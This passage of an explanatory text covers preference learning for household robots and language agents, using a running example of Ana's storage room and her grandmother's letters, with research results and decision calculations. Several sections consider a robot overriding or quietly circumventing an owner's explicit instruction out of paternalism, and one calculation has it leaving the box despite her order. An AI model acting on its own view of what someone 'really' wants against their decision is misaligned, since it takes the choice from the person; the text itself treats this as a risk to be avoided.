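|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Shown any other path | The path they showed |
| Push | Pushed in any other way, or not at all | The planned path, bent by the push |
| Switching the robot off | Left it running | Staying still from then on |
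| Instruction | Given another instruction | Any behaviour that fits the words |
| Written reward function | Written a different one | What the robot would do with it in the expected environment |
| Scolding | Praised the robot | What the person had expected it to do |

The middle column explains why people don't take one another literally. A robot that never moves is obeying the instruction "Do not go into the water". But a person who wanted the robot to stay still would have told it to, so the robot should infer that the person wants it to go somewhere by land. Likewise, a robot that tears out Ana's shelves has cleared the storage room, but she would have mentioned the shelves if she had wanted them removed.

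Using the same formula for different kinds of evidence, the robot can multiply their probabilities to get a single posterior. It can also learn from which kind of correction a person chooses. If Ana switches the robot off when she could have said "not there", she probably thought stopping it mattered more than redirecting it.

All this assumes the robot has the right list of options, knows what each one stands for and uses a suitable β for each kind of evidence. Mistakes in the list especially endanger the letters. If Ana has forgotten that the old box exists, but the robot assumes she could have said "but keep the old box", it will take her silence as permission and put P(K) at 0.23 instead of 0.58. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that each piece of evidence is independent of the others once the reward function is known. If Ana says "not there" three times because the robot didn't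 hear her, the robot should not count that as three corrections. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may learn a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

### Keeping corrections in a memory

Robots that run on language models can store what they learn as written notes instead of in the model's weights. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built an agent that keeps separate notes for each user. Before acting, it looks for notes relevant to the request. If it finds none and the request is ambiguous, it asks the user to clarify. If the user corrects the result, a language model checks whether the correction contains a lasting preference and, if so, summarises it. The agent then adds the summary as a new note or uses it to rewrite the most similar existing note.

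In the researchers' example, Kate tells the agent that her favourite drink is Coke. The next day she is sleepy, and the agent brings her a Coke. She says she prefers tea when she is sleepy, so the agent adds this to its notes. Later it brings her tea when she is sleepy, but she now prefers coffee, so it has to revise the note again. The agent can easily record a condition like sleepiness in a note, whereas a reward function would need a feature for it.

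Liang and colleagues tested four versions of the agent on online shopping and simulated household requests, such as fetching the right drink. After a round of learning, they tested each version without feedback. Then they changed the users' preferences, let each version learn again and repeated the test. The table gives the share of tasks that each version completed correctly.

| Version | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
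|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks first, but gets no corrections | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Gets corrections, but never asks | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Asks first and gets corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Most of the improvement came from corrections. In the household tests, the version that only asked questions did worse than a version with no memory once preferences had changed. Its notes seemed to answer every question, so it stopped asking and kept acting on outdated preferences. The researchers also prove that an agent without corrections can keep making mistakes indefinitely after a change, because nothing it observes reveals the change. An agent that updates after its first mistake needs to make only about one mistake per change, if it is otherwise sure what to do and the correction shows it the right action.

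One mistake per change is a good rate for drinks, but not for letters, because Ana's correction would come after the truck had crushed them. She might not even notice for months that the box was gone, whereas the simulated users, mostly language models, gave feedback promptly whenever the agent got something wrong. Rewriting notes is also risky, because the new text replaces the old. If a summary turns "not there" into "keep the hall clear", the robot can't return to what Ana said unless it has also kept her words.

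### When the robot looks behind an instruction

In late October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision under which models should understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. The revised Spec treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, so they are in effect heavily weighted evidence. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what somebody wants. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes. Even a planner that knows what somebody values can fail to act on it.

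The obvious objection to treating Ana's words only as evidence is that a robot sure enough of its own theory about her could disregard them. She might say "throw that box out, I know what's in it", and the robot might keep the box because it has decided she will regret losing it. OpenAI recognises this danger in the Spec. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own and risks paternalism.

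A specific instruction is very strong evidence. Suppose there is a 2% chance that Ana would give this order if the letters mattered more to her than the space, and a 60% chance if they didn't. P(K) then falls from 0.58 to 0.04. A robot can therefore consider the purpose behind a vague order and still do as Ana says when she is clearly talking about the box.

This only works if the robot was unsure before the order. If its P(K) had been 0.999, the same order would have lowered it only to 0.97, and the robot would still have believed that Ana wanted the letters. Better evidence about Ana doesn't remove this problem, because the robot could still be just as certain and wrong, so the robot needs a separate rule about who decides.

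Under the Spec, a model may point out something the person has overlooked, such as the possibility that they will later regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. So the robot could tell Ana that the box contains her grandmother's letters, and take it out if she still wants it gone.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. Ana's row with her sister is a harder case. If she orders the robot to throw out her sister's gifts while she is still furious, waiting a day would probably serve her better, but the robot would be disobeying her for that day. It could suggest the delay and let her refuse. If it put the gifts in a cupboard and let her think they were gone, it would be making the decision for her, even if she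 thanked it later.

A robot that follows instructions literally has the same problem. If it throws out letters that Ana has forgotten, it has also acted on a decision she never made, and she can't get them back.

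## Asking people the right questions

The robot can avoid both mistakes by asking Ana about the box before touching it. A single answer could tell it what years of watching her would not. But a question is useful only if Ana can answer it and her answer depends on the fact the robot needs to learn. Many natural questions fail one of these tests.

### Comparison questions

Robotics researchers have mostly studied comparison questions, in which a person sees two options and says which is better. The options are often two short videos of a robot doing the same job in different ways. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents an influential method for choosing these questions and tests it on simulated driving. As Sadigh and colleagues point out, people find it hard to demonstrate some behaviours, such as the movements of an arm with many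 joints. They also find it hard to say how many points of reward a behaviour deserves. Ana could not easily score her letters out of 100, but she could probably say whether she would rather lose them or the old curtains.

Comparisons are easy to answer but carry little information. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) notes that each answer gives at most one bit. One bit can halve a set of equally likely possibilities, so ten perfect answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. Training a large neural network to predict someone's preferences can take thousands of comparisons. Nobody will answer thousands of questions about a storage room, so the robot has to choose its questions well.

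Sadigh and colleagues' program picks the comparison expected to rule out the largest volume of possible weights. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Asking Easy Questions* that this method can favour questions people can't answer. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 divides the possibilities in half, but nobody can tell those speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues also proved that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score. The method had worked in practice because the program's search usually stopped at some other question.

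### Choosing a question by information gain

Their alternative is to choose the question with the greatest information gain, which is how much the robot expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty. It can be written as

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer | weights)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a question that gets a "yes" with probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

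Uncertainty about which of two answers a person will give is 1 when both are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Information gain is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights. The remaining uncertainty is high when the person finds the question hard. The best questions are therefore ones that the person finds easy but whose answers the robot can't predict. If the robot holds up two identical mugs and asks which one the person prefers, both uncertainties are 1 and the gain is zero.

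After watching Ana put the box back on its shelf, the robot gave a probability of 0.58 to K, the hypothesis that the keepsakes matter more to her than the space. Suppose it asks, "Would you mind losing what is in this box?" and she answers correctly 90% of the time, so that she says yes with probability 0.9 under K and 0.1 under S. Then

P(yes) = 0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.1 = 0.564

The entropy of her answer is 0.99 bits. If the robot knew her priorities, 0.47 bits would remain, because she sometimes answers wrongly. The robot can therefore expect to gain about 0.52 bits of information about her priorities from her answer.

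Now suppose the robot asks, "Do you like a tidy home?" and 80% of people say yes under K and 90% under S. The two entropies are 0.630 and 0.616, so the gain is about 0.01.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | P(K) after "yes" | P(K) after "no" | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would you mind losing what is in this box? | 56% | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.52 bits |
| Do you like a tidy home? | 84% | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.01 bits |

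Ana can easily answer the second question. It is a poor question because people who treasure their keepsakes are almost as likely to like tidy homes as people who don't.

The first question is useful only if Ana knows what she would lose. If she thinks the box holds old phone chargers, she may say she wouldn't mind losing it. If this lowered the accuracy of her answer to 60%, the gain would fall to 0.03 bits, barely more than the gain from asking about tidiness. The robot would do better to ask whether it may open the box, and then show her a letter from it.

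Bıyık and colleagues tested whether people notice the difference between the two ways of choosing questions. Fifteen people compared videos of simulated driving and of a robot tossing objects into baskets, and twelve compared movements of a real robot. In each experiment, a participant answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

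Letting people say that two options are about equal also helps. In Bıyık and colleagues' model, if two chairs are worth the same to Ana, she says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each chair 27% of the time. If one chair is worth 3 more than the other, she picks it 88% of the time and says "about equal" 10% of the time. Simulated people gave fewer wrong answers when they could say "about equal".

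Working out the best series of questions in advance would take far too much computation, so the robot picks one at a time. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, if the list of possible questions is fixed, asking about three times as many questions this way gives at least 95% as much information as the best series.

A robot may also find that no comparison it can show in one place resolves its doubt about what a person values. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that therefore varies the surroundings as well as the behaviours it compares. The program samples several sets of weights that the person might have, plans the best behaviour for each, and looks for a pair of behaviours that would distinguish between them. It also changes the map, for example by replacing grass with gravel for a delivery robot, to find a more informative pair. In simulations and a user study, the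 program learned people's rewards more accurately and with fewer questions than earlier methods.

To find out whether Ana put the box back because she values it or because the shelf was closer, her robot could ask what she would have done if the sorting pile had been next to the shelf. But she would have to imagine the situation, and people do not always act as they predict.

### Asking about what demonstrations left out

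A robot usually has some evidence before it asks anything, and that evidence may be misleading. Suppose Ana shows her robot five times how to carry a mug of coffee across the table. She keeps the mug upright each time, but once she moves it past her laptop at a distance of 10 centimetres and another time at 60. She may not care how close the mug gets to the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on not spilling.

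Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this by giving every feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁w₁f₁ + … + βₙwₙfₙ)

If Ana pays no attention to the laptop, its β is zero, and her demonstrations are equally likely whatever weight she gives it. The demonstrations alone cannot show whether the weight or the attention was missing. They can, however, show the robot which features to ask about:

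1. Measure how much each feature varies from one demonstration to the next.
2. Compare this with simulated demonstrations, some by planners that care about the feature and some by planners that ignore it. Without this step, the robot could not tell whether a given variation in centimetres is large or small.
3. Use a language model to exclude features that hardly anyone would care about in this task.
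4. Find the set of neglected features that best explains the variation.

The robot then names a neglected feature and asks for more demonstrations. Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm carrying a mug. Their new demonstrations improved the learned behaviour by 0.021, where 1 is the difference between the worst available path and the best. When the robot asked for more demonstrations without giving a reason, the new ones made the behaviour worse by 0.018. Showing people what the robot had learned so far didn't help either. The gain from naming a feature is small, and it is partly due to the learning program, which was built to assume that people were attending to the named feature and to interpret their demonstrations accordingly.

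This still leaves the work to the person who struggled to demonstrate the task. A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with comparison questions. Usually, the robot takes what it inferred from the demonstrations as its prior and asks questions to refine it. But if it has wrongly concluded that laptops don't matter, it wastes its first questions correcting that mistake. The paper's method reshapes the prior before the first question, treating each kind of feature differently.

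| Feature | In the demonstrations | Prior for its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt of the mug | Consistent | Keep what the demonstrations suggest |
| Distance from the laptop | Varied, though it probably matters | Discard the estimate and allow any weight |
| Distance from an apple | Varied, and probably irrelevant | Stay close to zero |

The program holds the last kind of weight more tightly near zero the more often a language model, asked ten times, calls the feature irrelevant. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is now about the laptop, so a robot that maximises information gain will pick pairs of paths that differ in their distance from the laptop, without needing an extra rule.

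The robot can also tell the person that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and ask them to focus on that when comparing the two paths. It then interprets the answer as if only that distance had influenced the person's choice.

Merker and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people in two scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a sharp utensil near a stove. Each scene had four features that mattered and four that didn't, and the simulated person neglected one or two of the four that mattered. Over all 20 combinations, the reshaped prior led to 13.0% better behaviour than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in one of the stove scene's combinations.

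In these simulations, when the teacher had neglected one feature, the explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. Answers about the laptop alone don't show how to balance the laptop against spilling, so the program eventually gave the laptop too much weight. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again once the robot has learned enough about the neglected feature, but leave this to later work.

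They then ran a study in which 12 people answered ten questions for each of two tasks, under four conditions. The reshaped prior and the explanation each improved the learned behaviour, and together they improved it most. Both effects were large, with a partial η² (a measure of effect size from 0 to 1) of 0.92 for the prior and 0.87 for the explanation. Explanations may have helped these people more than they helped the simulated ones because real people struggle to weigh four things at once.

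| Version | Workload (0 to 100) | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prior, no explanation | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Reshaped prior, no explanation | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Standard prior with explanation | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Reshaped prior with explanation | 17.2 | 2.08 |

When the robot explained its questions, people found them easier to answer and better understood their purpose. However, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. Some participants disliked having to focus on one feature, and one was unsure how much to prioritise it over the others.

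Merker and colleagues also compared these ratings with those of the people who had guided the arm by hand in the earlier study. Physical effort averaged 3.8 out of 100 for questions and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for demonstrations, but this difference was not significant.

The study leaves out much of what would make the problem hard in Ana's home. A simulated teacher, not the participants, gave the demonstrations, and the researchers told the program which feature that teacher had neglected. They also told participants what the robot should take into account, so the study measured how well people could pass on four known goals. With Ana, the robot would have to work out for itself which feature she had neglected. If it wrongly picked one, it would discard something she had taught it well.

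### Open questions

A comparison question can only cover options and features that the robot already considers. An open question, such as "Is there anything in the storage room I should be careful with?", could bring up something the robot had no feature for, such as that Ana's grandmother wrote the letters. But it is difficult to turn Ana's answer into something the robot can act on.

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, do this with goals written as ordinary sentences. Someone planning a cake may begin with "buy cake ingredients", then say that it is for twelve people, then add that it can't contain dairy. After each exchange, their system, GOOD, uses a language model to propose new sets of goals and remove those that no longer fit. In one version, the model also compares the sets in pairs and judges which is likelier. A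 set gets two points for each win or loss and one for a tie, and the system estimates its chance of winning as

points for wins / (points for wins + points for losses)

If "clear the room but keep anything from her grandmother" wins three comparisons and loses one, it scores 6 / 8 = 0.75. The system acts on sets that score high enough and can keep discussing the rest with Ana. She could read and correct the list more easily than a table of weights.

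Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or outperformed systems that relied on the conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost. Language models simulated the users and did most of the scoring, although human raters ranked the systems similarly in a small check.

In a separate test with 30 multiple-choice questions, comparing pairs found the right answer every time when it was among the candidates, while asking the model directly for the most likely candidate or for probabilities found it 56% to 63% of the time. But when the model had to generate the candidates itself, comparing pairs was right only 33% of the time, no better than simpler methods. A robot could therefore rank its candidates carefully and still miss that Ana made her grandmother a promise, if that possibility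 is not among them.

Sometimes the person speaks first but makes a vague request, such as "help me with the laundry." *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) handles such requests by learning which kinds of help the person wants. The system observes what they do alone and what they ask the robot to do, and rates each task on 15 demands, including lifting, bending and memory. Suppose Ana takes things down from high shelves herself but asks the robot to pick things up from the floor. A simple statistical model learns that she wants help with bending. When she makes a vague request, a language model lists possible tasks, and the system multiplies each task's relevance by the chance that she would want help with it. A task with a relevance of 0.7 and a chance of 0.8 scores 0.56, so it ranks above one with 0.9 and 0.3, which scores 0.27. The robot then asks her about the highest-scoring tasks,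 such as whether to bring her a cup.

Aliasghari and Nejat showed the system videos of a user who avoided reaching up, bending down or lifting heavy things. They ran ten trials of each scenario. At least one of the system's top two suggestions was useful and of the right kind in 9 of the trials about reaching and all of those about bending and lifting. Without the learned preferences, neither suggestion was of the right kind in 7 of the trials about reaching and 6 of those about lifting. But the language model took about a minute to produce its suggestions, and a faster setting that took just over 20 seconds did worse. Nobody has yet tested whether real users want the help it offers. A robot that knew which chores Ana hands over would also still know little about which of her things she treasures.

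The robot can also ask while someone is using an object. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo et al., 2026) describes a system that sees through a person's smart glasses. When the person picks up a cup, the system identifies what a robot might later have to do with it and what personal knowledge that would require, such as who owns the cup. It drops anything it already knows, then scores each remaining gap from 0 to 2 for relevance to the current activity and again for usefulness. It multiplies the two scores and asks about the gap with the highest result. If the person is drinking, it might ask what they usually drink from that cup.

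### How clinicians ask about priorities

Doctors who treat older people with several illnesses face a problem much like the robot's. The guidelines for each illness recommend treatments, and a patient may accept every one without anyone asking what all the pills and appointments are for. Patient Priorities Care, an approach developed in the United States, starts with that question. It works roughly as follows:

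1. A trained facilitator asks the patient what matters most in life, such as family or independence.
2. Together they turn this into a specific and realistic goal, such as walking to a granddaughter's school twice a week.
3. The facilitator asks which treatments and health tasks the patient finds helpful and which are too much trouble.
4. The patient chooses the one thing they most want to change.
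5. The doctor uses these priorities to decide which treatments to start, continue or stop.

In 2019, the geriatrician Mary Tinetti and her colleagues reported a trial of the approach with 366 older patients in Connecticut, of whom 163 went through this process and the rest had their usual care. On a 150-point scale, patients' ratings of how burdensome their treatment was fell by about 5 points more with the new approach. Doctors stopped medicines for 52% of the patients who went through the process, compared with 34% of the others. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of these results. Stopping more medicines is only indirect evidence that care matched what patients wanted.

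A robot could copy the order of the questions. Before it asks about any box, it could ask Ana what she wants the room for and what she would be sorry to lose. If she wants a place for her son's desk, the robot knows roughly how much floor to clear. If she says "anything of my grandmother's", it has a reason that applies to all forty boxes, whereas a comparison between two boxes might apply only to those two. The third step is also useful, because the robot should find out whether she is willing to spend an evening sorting. It could then ask which one thing to get right today, and check each later decision against her answers.

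A robot would find it harder to copy the facilitator. A good facilitator notices when a patient is repeating what the family wants to hear, and knows enough about illness to tell whether a goal is realistic. The method also relies on people speaking for themselves, so the robot would need to be more careful with Ana's answers about her son's old drawings.

### When the question shapes the answer

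The calculations so far assume that Ana has a preference before the robot asks about it. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found good reason to doubt this in experiments published in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets like these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Yet many people who chose the first bet put a higher price on the second. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this every time they had chosen the safer bet of a pair. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers at a Las Vegas casino. One explanation is that people think mainly about the amounts of money when they name a price, but more about the chance of winning when they choose. Slovic concluded that people often construct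 their preferences when somebody asks for them. Ma and colleagues cite this view as a reason for letting goals change during a conversation.

Something similar could happen with the letters. If the robot asks how many square metres of floor the box is worth, Ana will think about floor space and may give a low number. If it asks which she would miss more, the letters or the space, she will probably think of her grandmother. Both answers would be honest, and the robot could not tell which one reflects her real priorities. She may not have an exact rate at which she would trade letters for floor space until a question makes her think of one.

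This is also a problem for Merker and colleagues' explanations, since asking people to focus on the laptop may make it seem more important to them than it really is. Their method reduces this effect by using the answers only to learn about the named feature, but it still has to weigh that feature against the others. Bıyık and colleagues had participants rank the features before answering, to encourage consistent choices. Consistent choices make a reward function easier to learn, but the ranking may have created some of that consistency.

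Part of the problem is bad wording, which a designer can fix. "Should I keep this box?" encourages people to say yes. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Ana will agree with whatever the robot proposes, and otherwise she answers correctly 90% of the time. A yes should then raise P(K) from 0.58 to 0.74. A robot that ignored her tendency to agree would put it at 0.93. If the robot later asks, "Should I throw this box out?" and she says yes again, her two answers cancel out and P(K) returns to 0.58. The robot could more simply mention both options in one question and let her say that she doesn't know.

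For important decisions, the robot can ask in two ways and see whether the answers agree. If Ana would keep the letters however it asks, the wording hardly matters. If her answer changes, the robot should treat her preference as unsettled rather than average the two answers into one precise weight. It could ask for her reasons, show her the letters and the space her son's desk would need, and come back the next day. This might change her mind, so her new answer would no longer measure what she wanted before. But if she has to form a preference anyway, she should have the relevant facts and time to think.

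The objection is strongest when someone is nearly indifferent, because a small shift in emphasis can change the answer. Those are often the cases where a mistake does the least harm. The objection is weaker for things people have cared about for years. Ana may not be able to put an exact price on her grandmother's letters and still be certain she would hate to lose them.

### The burden of being asked

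Even a perfect question takes some of Ana's time and attention, and whether the answer is worth that depends on what is at stake. The effort depends on whether she or the robot has to notice what the robot doesn't know, and on when the robot asks. Hu and colleagues measured this effort with 18 people who put away everyday objects in a mock home. In one round, participants decided what to teach the robot. In another, the robot asked questions after they had finished, and in a third, it asked while they worked.

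| Rating from 1 to 7 | Person decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of judging what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Need to recall the situation | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

The robot's questions clearly made it easier for people to know what to teach. One participant said that without the questions, they would hardly have mentioned what they used an object for or where they kept it. When the robot asked during the task, people didn't have to reconstruct what they had been doing. Asking then seemed to interrupt them more, though the evidence for this was weak. Overall workload barely changed with the timing of the questions, so timing mostly affected which kind of effort people made.

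Eleven of the 18 participants preferred questions during the task, five preferred them afterwards and two preferred to decide for themselves. One liked chatting while working, and another wanted to answer later in a comfortable place. The robot should therefore let people postpone a question and learn when each person likes to answer. The participants were 19 to 33 years old and only pretended that the objects were theirs, so the study doesn't show how people feel about being asked about their own keepsakes. It also didn't test whether the answers helped a robot do a better job.

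People could not always tell whether they had told the robot enough, even when it asked them questions. One participant wondered whether the things it hadn't asked about were unimportant or whether it had overlooked them. Another complained that the robot said it had remembered an answer without saying what the answer was. Ana's robot could address both complaints by telling her, for example, that it will keep anything in her grandmother's handwriting but still doesn't know what to do with the photographs. If it has misunderstood her, she can correct it while the boxes are still in the room.

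## Deciding whether to act, ask or leave things alone

The robot can throw the box out, leave it where it is, or ask Ana. A question is worth her time only if it leads to a better result than the other two choices. To compare them, the robot needs to know how bad each kind of mistake would be for her and how probable K is, where K is the hypothesis that the keepsakes matter more to Ana than the space. After the robot saw her put the box back on its shelf, P(K) was 0.58, although that figure depends on the β the robot assumed.

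Suppose that throwing the box out costs Ana 100 if K is true and gains her 5 if S is true. Leaving the box changes nothing, so it counts as 0, and answering a question costs her 1. Throwing the box out is then worth

0.58 × (−100) + 0.42 × 5 = −55.9

If Ana always answers correctly, the robot will throw the box out only when S is true, so asking is worth

0.42 × 5 − 1 = 1.1

Asking is the best choice, but it is only slightly better than leaving the box where it is, because the most Ana can gain is some floor space.

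| P(K) | Throw it out | Leave it | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 5% | −0.3 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 58% | −55.9 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 90% | −89.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

With these numbers, asking is best when P(K) is between 1% and 80%. Below 1%, a question would prevent less expected loss than it causes by bothering Ana. Above 80%, the robot can leave the box alone without asking. The robot should therefore ask even if it is 98% sure she would rather have the space, but not if it is 81% sure she wants the keepsakes.

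The robot is also guessing how bad each outcome would be for Ana, but the main conclusion doesn't depend much on those guesses. At 0.58, throwing the box out is worse than leaving it unless the harm to her from losing the keepsakes is below about 3.6, which is less than the benefit she would get from the floor space.

Information gain cannot replace this calculation, because it doesn't measure how much the answer matters. If the robot has no idea which of two mugs Ana wants for her tea, her answer provides a full bit of information, but the wrong mug does no harm. At a P(K) of 2%, a perfect answer about the box provides only 0.14 bits but could save the letters. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a system that weighs its uncertainty about a person's goal against a penalty for interrupting them. The penalty is high just after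 a question and falls with time. This is a sensible way to avoid pestering people, but the robot would also need to multiply its uncertainty by the stakes.

### When answers can be wrong

Now suppose that Ana's answers are right 90% of the time. If she says "throw it out",

P(K | "throw it out") = 0.58 × 0.1 / (0.58 × 0.1 + 0.42 × 0.9) ≈ 0.13

Throwing the box out is better than leaving it only if P(K) is below 5/105, or 4.8%. So by its own calculation the robot should still leave the box, even though Ana has just told it to throw the box out. A second independent "throw it out" would lower P(K) to 1.7%, and then the robot could go ahead.

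But a second question carries the same penalty as the first. The next table gives the value of each plan when the robot starts at 0.58.

| How often Ana's answers are right | Ask once and do as she says | Ask again before throwing anything out |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −4.9 | −0.3 |
| 95% | −1.9 | +0.3 |
| 99% | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| 100% | +1.1 | +0.7 |

At 90%, both plans are worse than leaving the box alone, which is worth 0. The robot would do better to wait until it can get a more reliable answer, for example by showing Ana one of the letters when she next comes into the room. If it has ten boxes to ask about, it could also interrupt her once for all of them instead of once for each.

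Asking Ana again helps only if her second answer is independent of her first. If she is mistaken about what the box holds, she will say "throw it out" both times for the same reason, and P(K) should stay at 13%. The robot can remove that shared cause of error by showing her a letter before asking again. If she still wants the letters gone, the robot should do as she says.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) works out a similar choice for a robot that has failed at a task. The robot can carry out the repair that matches its own diagnosis, or first ask a person, whose answer may be wrong or no help. With the paper's costs, a robot whose diagnosis is right 40% of the time expects to lose 7.0 by acting and 5.4 by asking. At 80%, it expects to lose 3.0 by acting and 4.8 by asking, so it should act. The boundary moves a great deal with the cost of a question:

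| Cost of a question | Ask if the robot's own diagnosis is right less often than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 10 | Never ask |

A robot should decide whether to ask based on its own accuracy. If it can't recognise the grandmother's handwriting, it should ask, even if another robot might be able to recognise it.

### Acts that cannot be undone

Most of the caution in these calculations comes from one number, the 100 that Ana loses if her letters go into the truck. Suppose instead that the bin stays in the yard for a week, the robot tells her what is in it, and getting the letters back would cost her only 3. Throwing the box out is then worth

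0.42 × 5 − 0.58 × 3 ≈ 0.4

and it beats leaving the box whenever P(K) is below 62.5%. The robot knows no more about Ana than before, but the break-even point has moved from 4.8% to 62.5% because she can reverse the mistake.

A robot that is unsure should therefore look for a reversible way to do the job before it asks anything. It could carry the box down to the cellar, which clears the floor and leaves the decision open. This works only if Ana finds out in time. If nobody tells her the box is in the cellar, it is not much better than lost, and a week's delay before the bin is collected does not help if she never looks inside.

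Leaving things alone isn't always safe either. It counts as 0 here because nothing happens to the box while the robot waits for an answer. If a pipe were dripping on the box, the letters would get worse every hour, so the robot should move the box first and ask afterwards.

### Calibrated requests for help

All this arithmetic takes the robot's probabilities at face value. A robot that plans with a language model has to get them from the model, and language models are often confident and wrong. KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) presented in *Robots That Ask For Help*, was an influential early answer. It does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate, because it checks them against examples:

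1. For each request, a language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. Beforehand, the researchers collect a few hundred requests with known right answers and note how much probability the model gave to the right option each time.
4. They set a threshold that the right option passes in, for example, 85% of those cases, with a small allowance for chance.
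5. The robot keeps every option that passes the threshold. If only one is left it acts, and otherwise it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives "put the box in the bin" a score of 0.55 and "leave it on the shelf" a score of 0.30. Both scores are above the threshold, so the robot asks. This statistical method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the robot will choose correctly at the target rate, as long as new requests resemble the examples and the person answers correctly.

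In one test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which were available to the program. With a target success rate of 75%, the robot completed 74% of the tasks and asked for help at 58% of the steps. A version that used the model's raw probabilities needed help at 72% of the steps to do about as well, and a robot that never asked completed 38% of the tasks. In another test, the system asked for help in 86% of cases with a weaker language model, up from 67%, but still met its target. A home robot should also ask for help more often when its model is less knowledgeable.

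The guarantee has two weaknesses for Ana's purposes. First, it assumes that people answer correctly, but they sometimes don't. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo, because it makes this assumption, does nothing to make its questions easy to answer. Second, the guarantee counts all mistakes alike. A target of 85% allows 15% of choices to be wrong, and those mistakes could all involve keepsakes rather than empty cartons. Later work has kept the same basic approach. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), for example, applies conformal prediction to a vision-language model that judges a robot's possible actions.

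Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, starts from the costs instead. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and the robot can carry it out, ask or refuse. Whoever runs the robot fills in how bad each combination would be:

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot picks the action with the lowest expected loss, so the values in the table determine the thresholds. If an instruction can only be clear or ambiguous, the robot carries it out when it is more than 83% sure that the instruction is clear. If the instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot has to be 95% sure that it is clear. Someone who changes a value in the table doesn't have to retune anything else.

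Derner's program estimates probabilities by combining ten sampled answers from a language model with the model's ratings of how ambiguous, impossible or risky the instruction is. The ten answers are often unanimous, so the ratings help distinguish cases that would otherwise look equally certain. On household instructions, the average penalty per decision was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, which included a prompt that listed the penalties for the model. The program carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. In two new settings, a production cell and a mobile robot, it was significantly better in only half of the comparisons, but never significantly worse.

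These tests used text and small models. They also applied the calculation to instructions, and "clear the storage room" is a clear instruction. To protect the letters, the robot would have to repeat the calculation when it picks up the box.

### Assistance games

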